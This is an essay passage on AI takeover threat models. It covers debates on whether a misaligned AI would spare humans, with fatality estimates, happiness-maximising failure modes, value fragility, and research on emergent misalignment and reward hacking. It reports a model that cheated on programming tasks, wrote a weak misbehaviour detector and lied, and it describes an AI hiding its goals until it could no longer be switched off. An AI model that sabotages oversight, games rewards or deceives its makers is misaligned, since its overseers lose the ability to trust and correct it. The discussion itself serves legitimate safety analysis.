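An AI that valued people only for their usefulness would keep them until it found something better, and would make them happy only if happiness made them more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people could not rely on their usefulness to keep them alive and well. For people to live well, the AI would have to care about them directly, at least a little. Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely that is, and the question remains open.

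### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are much too confident that an AI would have no kindness at all. By kindness he means that the AI is willing to spend some of its resources, even an amount too small to miss, on giving weaker agents what they want.

Humans have some kindness in this sense. They kill cows because they want beef, but they wouldn't kill every cow for an arbitrarily small benefit. Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. He understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. If so, they expect an AI to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

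He also thinks that messy goals make a little kindness more likely. Suppose that an AI has 1,000 separate motives of equal strength, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being kind. If the motives are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (999/1000)^1000

or about 63%. But if the same process determined all the motives together, they might all be kind or all be unkind, and the probability could be as low as 0.1%. Christiano's argument is stronger the less the AI's motives have in common.

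One objection is that every species may imagine its own quirks are common. If people predicted that AIs would enjoy art, they would be choosing art as their example because they happen to enjoy it. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because even an unkind species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of our history. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives and allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would have a different history, so he expects practically no kindness from it. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. If many separate causes made people kinder, then no single one was essential, and other minds would probably have some causes of their own. For example, developers reward AIs for behaviour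 that people like, and train them to imitate human writing.

Christiano does find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, and it might have made us less kind if it had kept shaping us as we became more intelligent. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano agrees that if kindness is often a serious disadvantage in training, the AI will eventually lose it, but he sees no reason why a trillionth of kindness would usually be a disadvantage.

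### Would slight concern be enough?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much an AI would give up by sparing people. He thinks the main loss would come from delay. The AI would have to move people into shelters before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable, and some distant galaxies would pass out of its reach while it waited. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually use. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might use only about a trillionth.

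But a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, as a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out. The commenter argued that an AI could care slightly about people and still give them nothing, just as someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time.

Whether the commenter is right depends on how the AI's preferences work. Call the share of resources it spends on its main goal *x* and the share it spends on people *k*, where *x* + *k* = 1, and suppose that it gives people a weight of one millionth. If it wants the highest value of

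0.999999*x* + 0.000001*k*

it should spend nothing on people, because every unit of resources does more for its main goal. But if it wants the highest value of

0.999999 log *x* + 0.000001 log *k*

it should spend exactly a millionth on people. In this second case, the more it has already spent on something, the less it gains by spending more.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means actually being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that this was true of humans, but saw little reason to expect it of an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. This objection points to a serious gap in the argument from messy goals. An AI with many motives is more likely to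 have a kind one, but that motive may not get a share of the resources.

An AI could also care enough to spare people but not enough to give them anything else. One of Greenblatt's readers imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills. It gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from using eight million stars, so it would spare them if doing so meant losing fewer stars than that. If sparing them meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would kill them. In either case it would never give them a star, because it would gain more points by using the star itself.

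### Many ways to be kind

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, those alive today might well have an enjoyable future. His main reply is that there are many other ways to satisfy the preferences of weaker agents, and most of them would go badly for people. He and Yudkowsky give examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*:

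- The AI grants any wish, within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and most of them ruin their minds or lives with foolish wishes.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, however much they come to hate them.
- It counts every animal as a person, and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.
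- It copies people's brains into a computer and leaves them alone, and whoever first masters the system becomes dictator until the stars die.

They don't predict any of these outcomes in particular. They think an AI's concern for people would get mixed up with its other preferences. Conservationists, for example, might want to preserve nature but remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change some things about it.

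Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. An ordinary person who tries to help some creatures and finds that they hate the help will try something else. People often respect others by letting them run their own lives, without first working out what those people would want if they were perfectly wise. An AI that was unsure what people wanted could ask them, or leave them alone with a small share of the universe.

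Soares answered that people might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophies. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien species, we would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to fulfil its wishes.

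Another participant, Oliver Habryka, asked why a kind AI would favour the people who happened to be alive. After enough reflection, it might come to care about all the minds that could exist, and prefer to create ones it liked better. This would be a danger even if the AI were much kinder than Christiano's argument requires.

The discussion made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people and "warp them in some direction it prefers", although he still thought it more likely to kill them. Christiano's reply about asking people what they want seems right for the crudest cases, since an AI that gave any weight to people's opinions would hardly need advanced philosophy to learn that they don't want to die. The reply is less convincing about gradual changes, because people might welcome each one.

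### What can one example show?

Humans evolved to be slightly kind even though nothing was trying to make them so. This is good evidence that kindness isn't fantastically rare among intelligent minds. In Soares's summary, Christiano starts with about a 50% chance that kindness will arise again, which details of human history might lower to 10%, but not to 0.1%. This seems a fair way to reason from a single case while we have no good theory of where kindness comes from.

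The way humans treat weaker creatures is less encouraging. We probably spend more than a millionth of our resources on animals' welfare, but we spend far more on eating them, and our kindness hasn't stopped us from breeding chickens that can't walk. An AI that had taken over would probably have no use for people, so they would be more like horses after the invention of the car. The number of horses fell dramatically, and the rest were kept largely because some people liked having them around.

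We also don't know what humans, our example of a kind species, would do with an AI's power. Nobody has ever faced the most relevant test, which is choosing between preserving another species and rearranging its atoms into something they like better. People protect wild animals partly because they can't yet make anything to replace them.

### Could people trade with it?

Economists have shown that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

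| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Some people hope that the law of comparative advantage would protect humans from a superintelligence. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. For example, Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but both countries save time when Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

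The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving the other side alone, not with taking what the other side has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the law predicts mutual benefits only under certain conditions, which would probably not hold between people and a superintelligence. Suppose a field can feed a worker whose labour is worth $10 a day to the AI, while the AI could make $1,000 a day by covering the field with machines. The AI would gain more from trading with the worker than from leaving the worker alone, but it would gain even more from taking the field.

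People would have more to offer before the AI won. If they controlled whether to release it, they could demand half the universe in return. But Soares points out that they would have to know whether it would keep its promise. A paperclip maximiser that planned to cheat would make the same promise, and if people believed it, it would get twice as many paperclips as one that kept its word. He suspects that anyone who understood the AI well enough to tell the difference could build a good AI instead.

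An AI might keep people alive because somebody else would give it something in return. If it expected to meet aliens, it might keep some humans, or store copies of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Some writers think it could also trade with civilisations it would never meet, if each side could predict what the other would do. They call this acausal trade. Greenblatt gives such possibilities more weight than the AI's own kindness. In the comments on his notes, he estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, if it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

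One commenter replied that some buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, and others a pleasant zoo. A stored copy would take few resources to keep and could be offered to many kinds of buyer, so the AI would have little reason to keep people living freely on Earth. We also have no evidence about whether aliens exist or what they would pay for. The argument from trade gives a reason not to be certain that everyone would die, but it hardly supports a figure as high as 75%.

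### From conflict to extermination

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that conflicting goals and a tendency to seek power make powerful AIs dangerous. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that neither has to end in humanity's destruction. Countries have conflicting goals but don't usually exterminate one another. Like Thorstad, Svarc argues that an AI could want power without doing whatever it takes to get it, for example because it also wanted to avoid violence or defer to people.

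Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were "sympathetic to the general point". But countries keep the peace partly by threatening one another, which works only between opponents of roughly similar strength. People could not deter a vastly more powerful AI. The philosophers also warned that AIs might seek power more dangerously if people kept deleting and replacing them and frustrating their goals.

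If an AI has already won, their point about deterrence removes most of the reassurance in Svarc's comparison with countries. The remaining reassurance is Svarc's suggestion that the AI may have other goals that restrain it, which is close to Christiano's argument for kindness.

Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that AIs would leave people alive but poor. If competition for resources led the AIs to push people down to bare subsistence, they ask, why wouldn't it lead them to push people below that? This is a good question about AIs with no concern for people, but an AI with very slight concern might stop at subsistence, because keeping people alive would use so few of its resources. For example, it might boil the oceans but leave people in shelters.

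### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, an average of about half of all people would die, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI rewrites their minds without their consent so drastically that they effectively become different people. By extinction he means that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

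He arrives at these numbers by considering several causes of death:

1. **Industry.** He gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own kindness or because of trade. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that such a small motive would not be enough, for example because AIs were racing one another. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from its industry. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.
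2. **Hostile or intrusive goals.** An AI might want to kill people, or to change them into something else. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.
3. **The takeover itself.** An AI that was not yet secure might kill people to improve its chances. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

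Together, these give about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

In later comments he became less optimistic about industry, putting the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity at about 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

Christiano similarly gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, mainly through rapid industrialisation and conflict. In 2026, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's figures, and put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Soares expects people to die, but was not sure he would put the chance above 90%.

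Some of Greenblatt's readers were much more pessimistic. One gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a small reason to keep people alive. Using that figure instead of Greenblatt's 85% lowers the chance that such a reason exists and is enough to save them from about 70% to about 10%. Another reader expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover, and thought the result would probably be close to all or nothing, because people would fight back if an AI started to destroy the Earth around them, and it would then have to either hold back or kill nearly everyone. This reader compared the situation to air accidents, most of which kill either nobody or nearly everybody.

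None of these estimates rests on much evidence. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and he doesn't derive the 85% from anything more basic. He, Christiano and Shlegeris rely on many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be. But the pessimists have no better way to measure an unknown AI's kindness, so they aren't justified in being nearly certain that everyone would die.

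Christiano and Greenblatt don't offer their lower estimates as a reason to accept a takeover. Christiano thinks a takeover would be an irreversible decision and probably a mistake even if billions of people didn't die. Greenblatt expects the long-term future to be much worse under such AIs, even if they let people live. Soares thinks people could at best hope to live something like zoo animals. They might be comfortable, but only for as long as the AI wanted them to be.

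## Would people fare well under an AI that did maximise happiness?

An AI that wanted people to be happy would have a reason to keep them comfortable even when they were no use to it. But "make people happy" can mean several things. The AI might try to make people look happy or say they are, make living people feel happy, or fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. In ordinary life these tend to go together. Guests at a good dinner party smile and enjoy themselves, which adds a little to the world's happiness. But a very powerful AI could achieve any one of these goals without the others.

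### Smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose main emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more powerful ones, which would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when people were unhappy.

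Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so a tiny picture of a smile would not fool it.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answers that the machine would not be making a mistake. Suppose engineers train it on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and it labels them all correctly. It may have learned to pick out smiling people, or anything shaped like a smile. The engineers can't tell which from these pictures, because none shows a molecular smiley face. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. An enormous number of these ways match the engineers' labels on every training picture.

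Like other arguments that count possibilities, this one doesn't show that the machine would learn a bad rule. Trained networks often handle new pictures well, and Hibbard defended his machine's ability to recognise smiles. But he was proposing to have it produce smiles as well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith contrasts recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most catlike image possible, and suspects that the second task requires a more accurate concept of a cat. A program with a slightly odd concept can still sort most photographs correctly, but if it searches for the image that best fits that concept, it may find one that no human would call a cat.

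Yudkowsky also argues that the plan would fail even if the machine had exactly Hibbard's idea of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it would cut off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and mass-produce copies. One of his readers added that the smiles the machine could get from its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later. Its main reason for behaving well early on would therefore be to keep the programmers' trust.

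In 2004 Hibbard revised the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The revision doesn't solve the problem, because an AI built to maximise a sign of happiness will produce the sign in the easiest way it can. Chatbots that flatter their users are a mild example.

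### Electrodes and pills

An AI might instead care about what people feel. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal "make us happy" that puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The AI might know that its programmers would be horrified, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

Electrodes might not even produce happiness. Animals can want something without liking it, as the rats did, so an AI that judged pleasure by how hard people worked to keep the current on might give them endless craving. An AI that cared about the feelings themselves would try to avoid this mistake, and probably could if it understood the brain well enough.

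Constant pleasure would cause other problems. In a HedWeb posting, Pearce mentions that stimulating part of the brain can make everything seem funny, "even your child drowning before your eyes". He uses this to show that a feeling can misrepresent what is happening to someone else. It also shows that if people felt equally good whatever happened, nothing would feel wrong to them. They would therefore rarely have a reason to act, and they would depend on the AI for everything.

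If the AI looked after them perfectly, they would never feel any worse for this. Whether they had lost anything important would then depend on whether anything matters besides how people feel. Yudkowsky thinks other things do matter. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than real research. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

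Yudkowsky wants both discovery and the joy of it. He doesn't think discovery is valuable when nobody enjoys it, or that a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth anything. He also wants people to shape their own lives, so he would object if a powerful agent secretly arranged their futures, even if they never found out. He accepts that people usually do what makes them happy, but points out that happiness can be a welcome result of an action without being the only reason for it.

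### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, which would show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

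Most people say they would refuse. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to students in a study published in 2014, 84% said they would not enter the machine. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 77% said the same and 13% said they would enter.

But people may refuse because they dislike giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking small groups of American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in the machine because of a mix-up, and could either stay or return to reality. If all that mattered to them was living in the real world, nearly all should have chosen to return.

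| What the students learned about their real lives | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Only that they were very different | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

Half of the students turned down a life of wealth in Monaco, which suggests that attachment to a familiar life explains much of the resistance to Nozick's machine. It doesn't explain all of it, because about half of those who knew almost nothing about their real lives still chose to give up everything familiar to return to them.

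Weijers tried to remove the effect of familiarity by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences had happened in the machine. Fifty-five percent of participants said it would be best for him to spend the rest of his life in the machine.

These are small studies of imaginary choices, and people might choose differently if they really faced one. Still, the studies suggest that people disagree about how much reality matters. An AI that put everyone in the machine would override many people's wishes, and so would one that let nobody in. An AI could avoid this by letting people choose, but one that cared only about pleasure would do so only if it led to more pleasure.

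### Raising the baseline

Pearce's own proposal, which he calls hedonic recalibration, is much more attractive than electrodes. Some people are usually cheerful and others usually gloomy, and most return to roughly their normal mood after good or bad luck. Pearce would use biotechnology to raise that normal mood. People would still have better and worse days, but even the worse ones would feel good.

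Suppose that an evening with friends feels like 3 to someone, an evening alone like 1, and a visit to the dentist like −2. If recalibration adds 10 to each, they become 13, 11 and 8. The person still prefers friends to solitude by the same amount and has a reason to avoid toothache. Their choices also stay the same under uncertainty, because adding 10 to every possible result adds 10 to the expected value of every action. But if an electrode made every evening feel like 13, the person would have no reason to choose one evening over another.

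The arithmetic is different for choices about how long to live or how many children to have, because each extra year or person now brings an extra 10. The arithmetic also assumes that biologists could shift all of someone's moods by the same amount, which nobody yet knows how to do. But pleasure and motivation depend on partly separate brain chemistry, so it may be possible to raise one without greatly disturbing the other.

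Pearce told Yudkowsky that recalibration could leave most or all of a person's values as they were, including the belief that some things matter more than happiness. Yudkowsky granted that it might preserve much of who he was, but asked why he should do it if he didn't want to. That is a good reason not to force it on anyone, but not to withhold it from people with chronic pain or depression, who might want it very much. On HedWeb, Pearce says he expects most people who judge outcomes by whether they satisfy preferences would accept even a radical rise in everyone's mood if someone could bring it about "safely, intelligently and conservatively", though he calls this a big "if".

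People would be more likely to welcome this future than any other built around pleasure, but an AI that maximised happiness would not stop there. If it could raise the visit to the dentist from 8 to 13, it would. It would keep the differences between good and bad days only while they increased total pleasure. To keep them for any other reason, it would have to care about something besides happiness, such as what people want.

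### Replacing people with pleasure

An AI that maximised happiness might not keep people at all. Human bodies use a lot of energy on things other than pleasure. The AI could produce more pleasure with the same energy by making hedonium, perhaps a simple blissful mind running on a very efficient computer.

The case for creating hedonium comes from classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it. Suppose the resources that give one person 1 unit of pleasure could produce 1,000 units as hedonium. Turning ten billion people into hedonium would then destroy ten billion units of pleasure and create ten trillion. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong has to say what else matters enough to outweigh the difference. A utilitarian can add that we may reject hedonium mainly because it is unfamiliar, just as De Brigard's students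 seem to have preferred whatever life they already had.

This argument will persuade few people who don't already think that only pleasure matters. But it does follow from that view. Pearce says on HedWeb that turning everyone into hedonium seems to be the "inescapable outcome" of applying classical utilitarianism to the whole universe. He adds that if he expected a machine to become superintelligent very suddenly, and didn't especially want to be converted, he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as "a source of severe existential risk".

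Carlsmith compares the total utilitarian with the paperclip maximiser. Each would like to arrange all matter into its favourite pattern, which doesn't include living people, so either would kill everyone if it had enough power. Carlsmith concludes that people's safety depends less on which pattern an AI prefers than on what he calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it.

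Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one odd habit is spending their money on paperclips. Most of us would think this was their own business. In theory, a total utilitarian would want to put their resources to better use, and would also want to interfere with a man who watches trashy television but would get more pleasure from Mozart. A nice agent might agree that Mozart would be better and still leave the man alone. Carlsmith doesn't think we should satisfy every preference, partly because some people are sadists. But an AI with even this limited respect for others would not turn people into hedonium against their will.

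Pearce has suggested a compromise in which people keep the region they live in and self-copying probes fill the rest of the universe with hedonium. Classical utilitarians would get nearly everything they wanted, and most other people would have little reason to object. He wonders whether this is too optimistic. An AI whose only goal was more pleasure would not agree unless somebody could force it to, because it could turn the inhabited region into hedonium too.

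Even a classical utilitarian should worry that the AI might make the wrong thing. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a tiny program with a "happiness counter" set to an astronomically large number. If nothing in the program feels anything, a universe full of copies is worth no more than one full of paperclips. Pearce believes that ordinary digital computers can't feel anything, in which case hedonium running on them would contain no pleasure. Carlsmith adds that utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best. Some would want "hedonium-1" and others "hedonium-2", and each group might think the other's universe was largely wasted.

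### The Superhappies' offer

The novella *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) depicts a gentler version of this future. A human spaceship meets two alien species at the same star. The Babyeaters eat their own children, who are conscious and suffer. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves and can't bear to let it continue anywhere else. They are far more advanced than humanity, and they offer a deal in which all three species change. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, the Superhappies would take up art and humour, and everyone would eat babies that were not yet conscious.

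The story has two endings. In *Normal Ending*, humanity accepts. In what Yudkowsky called the "True Ending", the crew blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from human space, and 15 billion people die. He presumably expected readers to see why someone might sacrifice so many lives to stay human. But according to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions was that the "Normal Ending" was better.

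These readers may have accepted a change in human nature only as a lesser evil than 15 billion deaths, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be Superhappies. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter before the endings, one reader suggested a better deal, in which the aliens would switch off everyone's pain by default but people could choose to turn it back on. This would protect children who had never agreed to suffer, and let adults who thought pain was part of being human keep it. Another reader thought that art and jokes were not worth giving up one's identity for.

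The Superhappies are much safer for humans than an AI that only maximises hedonium, because they negotiate and offer to change their own values as well as humanity's. Some readers still found them frightening because humans were in no position to refuse.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky's objection to a future of pure happiness is part of a broader theory. He thinks human values are complex, meaning no single thing, such as pleasure, accounts for all of them. He also thinks they are fragile, so a powerful AI with nearly all of our values could still create an almost worthless future if it lacked an essential one.

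His best-known example is an AI that has every human value except the desire for novelty. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes this AI finding the best possible day and repeating it for ever. Another AI might value the feelings of love and discovery but not care whether anyone had really found a partner or learned anything. An AI that cared about achievements but not experience might make great discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

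Unlike people, an AI might not want novelty for its own sake, so it might not get bored with repeating the same day. Boredom appears to be useful to animals that have to learn. Parrots and dogs, which cope with changing surroundings, suffer from it, while spiders seem not to. But an AI would need to try new things only while it expected to find something better. After that, it could repeat the best thing it had found.

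Yudkowsky doesn't think every detail of human nature is essential. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values it would be worst to lose. He writes that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just a few such values.

Some simple mathematics shows when a small error would be disastrous. Let *U*(*x*) be the true value of a future *x*, and *V*(*x*) the value that the AI gives it. Suppose that the AI is never wrong by more than ε. If *x*\* is the best future and *x*′ is the AI's favourite, then

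*U*(*x*′) ≥ *V*(*x*′) − ε ≥ *V*(*x*\*) − ε ≥ *U*(*x*\*) − 2ε

Small errors in the AI's estimates of how good each future would be do little harm, as long as they are small for every possible future. If the best future is worth 100 and no estimate is off by more than 1, the AI will choose a future worth at least 98.

An AI that judges familiar futures almost correctly may still be dangerous if it badly misjudges a few strange ones. Suppose it gives a score of 150 to a future in which one day repeats endlessly, when the true value is 0. If every other future scores lower, it will choose the repeated day, even if all its other scores are accurate. An AI that ignored novelty might agree with us about almost everything in ordinary life, where no two days are exactly alike, and its mistake would matter only once it had the power to make every day the same.

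Carlsmith thinks that nobody has worked out the argument for fragility rigorously, and he points out that it seems to apply to people too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If fragility is as severe as Yudkowsky suggests, these friends are close to being paperclip maximisers from Carlsmith's point of view, and people with slightly different values should dread one another's ideal futures. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and he expects that many people, given complete power, would create a future far better than paperclips. He accepts that AIs may differ from us much more than we differ from one another, but he doubts that the characters of present-day AIs are that far from the human range.

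He also thinks some goals are much less fragile than others. If an AI gave real weight to how people judged their own lives, their objections to reliving the same day would count against repeating it. Caring about people in this way may be hard to get right, but it would make the AI's mistakes less dangerous, because people could object to errors its designers had not foreseen.

Yudkowsky relies less on fragility than he once did. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods are too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music. He expects an AI to learn some values that seem roughly right in training, and then to satisfy them in ways nothing like what its makers hoped for. He and Soares also think that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every value except novelty could almost certainly stop it before they finished. The example of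 the repeated day is therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast.

### When a near miss is worse than paperclips

The repeated day would at least be pleasant, and paperclips can't suffer. An AI whose goals were closer to human values could produce a much worse outcome than either, because it would want conscious beings to exist. If it valued their survival but not their comfort, it might keep them alive in misery. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that builds people a small world, which could be full of cruelty because the AI satisfies all their desires, including those for spite and vengeance that they might otherwise have outgrown.

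A rival might also threaten to torture people to get concessions from an AI that wanted them to be happy. The same threat would gain nothing from a paperclip maximiser. Nobody knows how likely such threats would be.

The simplest way a good goal could become a terrible one is if someone reversed it by accident. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of a paperclip maximiser's goal, it would try to get rid of paperclips. The same mistake in an AI that maximised happiness would make it create as much misery as possible.

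*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes something like this happening on a small scale. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue pieces of text. The training rewarded continuations that human raters would score highly, and penalised the model for drifting too far from ordinary language. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also changed the penalty in a way that kept the model writing natural English. The model was now rewarded for text the raters would like least. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

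The bug did no lasting harm, because the model could only write text and its makers could correct the code and start again. The results were also obviously bad to anyone who looked at them. A company would probably catch a reversal like this before it released a powerful AI, unless the AI understood what its makers wanted to see and hid its goal until they could no longer switch it off.

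## What goals does present-day training produce?

The OpenAI model learned to write obscene text because its reward was reversed, although nobody programmed it to do so. Other AI systems also get their goals, if they have any, indirectly through training. To find out what goals an arbitrarily built AI would probably have, we have to look at how developers train these systems and what the systems then do.

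### Three stages of training

The leading AI systems are language models, programs that produce text and can also use tools such as web browsers. Developers usually make one in three stages:

1. They give the program an enormous amount of human writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. To do this, it has to be able to continue a sermon, a ransom note or a physics paper.
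2. They train it to answer as one particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. They show it sample conversations, and reward answers that people or other AI models rate highly.
3. They set it tasks, such as programming problems, and reward it for succeeding. An automatic grader often decides whether it has succeeded.

At no stage do the developers write a goal into the program. In the last one, training tries to raise the model's average mark, which Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, write in simplified form as

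E[*f*(*y*, *y*\*)]

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the correct answer, *f* is the grader's mark, and E means the average over many tasks. Two models that always give the same answers get the same average mark, even if one aims to solve the problem and the other aims to please the grader.

In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Another program was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Both programs did well only while their surroundings stayed the same, like Belrose and Pope's frogs, which catch flies by aiming at small black dots.

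A language model learns a lot about people before anyone rewards it for succeeding at tasks, so it is harder to predict what it will learn from the rewards.

### When one bad habit spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

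*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. This suggests that the model was learning about the sort of character who would write the code it was trained on. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model that has read a lot of human writing may make that connection.

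Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law or cars could also cause it. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it any to copy.

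Wang and colleagues then found patterns of activity inside the model that the bad training had strengthened, one of which seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them behave better. The reasoning that some models wrote out before answering included references to playing a "bad boy". Further training on 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to remove the problem from a model trained on insecure code.

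So the bad training seems to have brought out a villainous character the model had already learned from human writing. This is very different from drawing a goal at random from all possible goals, most of which would have nothing to do with people.

Other researchers have found the same effect, but it is often small. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made answers worse in all four model families tested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that about 2% to 5% of answers were misaligned after such training, up from none. In the same paper, the rates for the "educational" version were at least as high, at about 5% to 7%. The margins of error are wide, but these results cast some doubt on the idea that the misalignment depends on the apparent motive behind the code.

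The usual remedies may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model can seem fixed but misbehave again when a question resembles its bad training, for example because it comes with a code template.

Companies sometimes reward cheating by accident, though none would deliberately train a model on thousands of answers with hidden flaws. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage its makers' work. When it had to write a tool for detecting misbehaving AIs, it wrote a weak one, probably to avoid detection. Further training made it behave well in conversation but not when programming. Strict instructions not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely, so the researchers tried telling the model during training that cheating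 was allowed.

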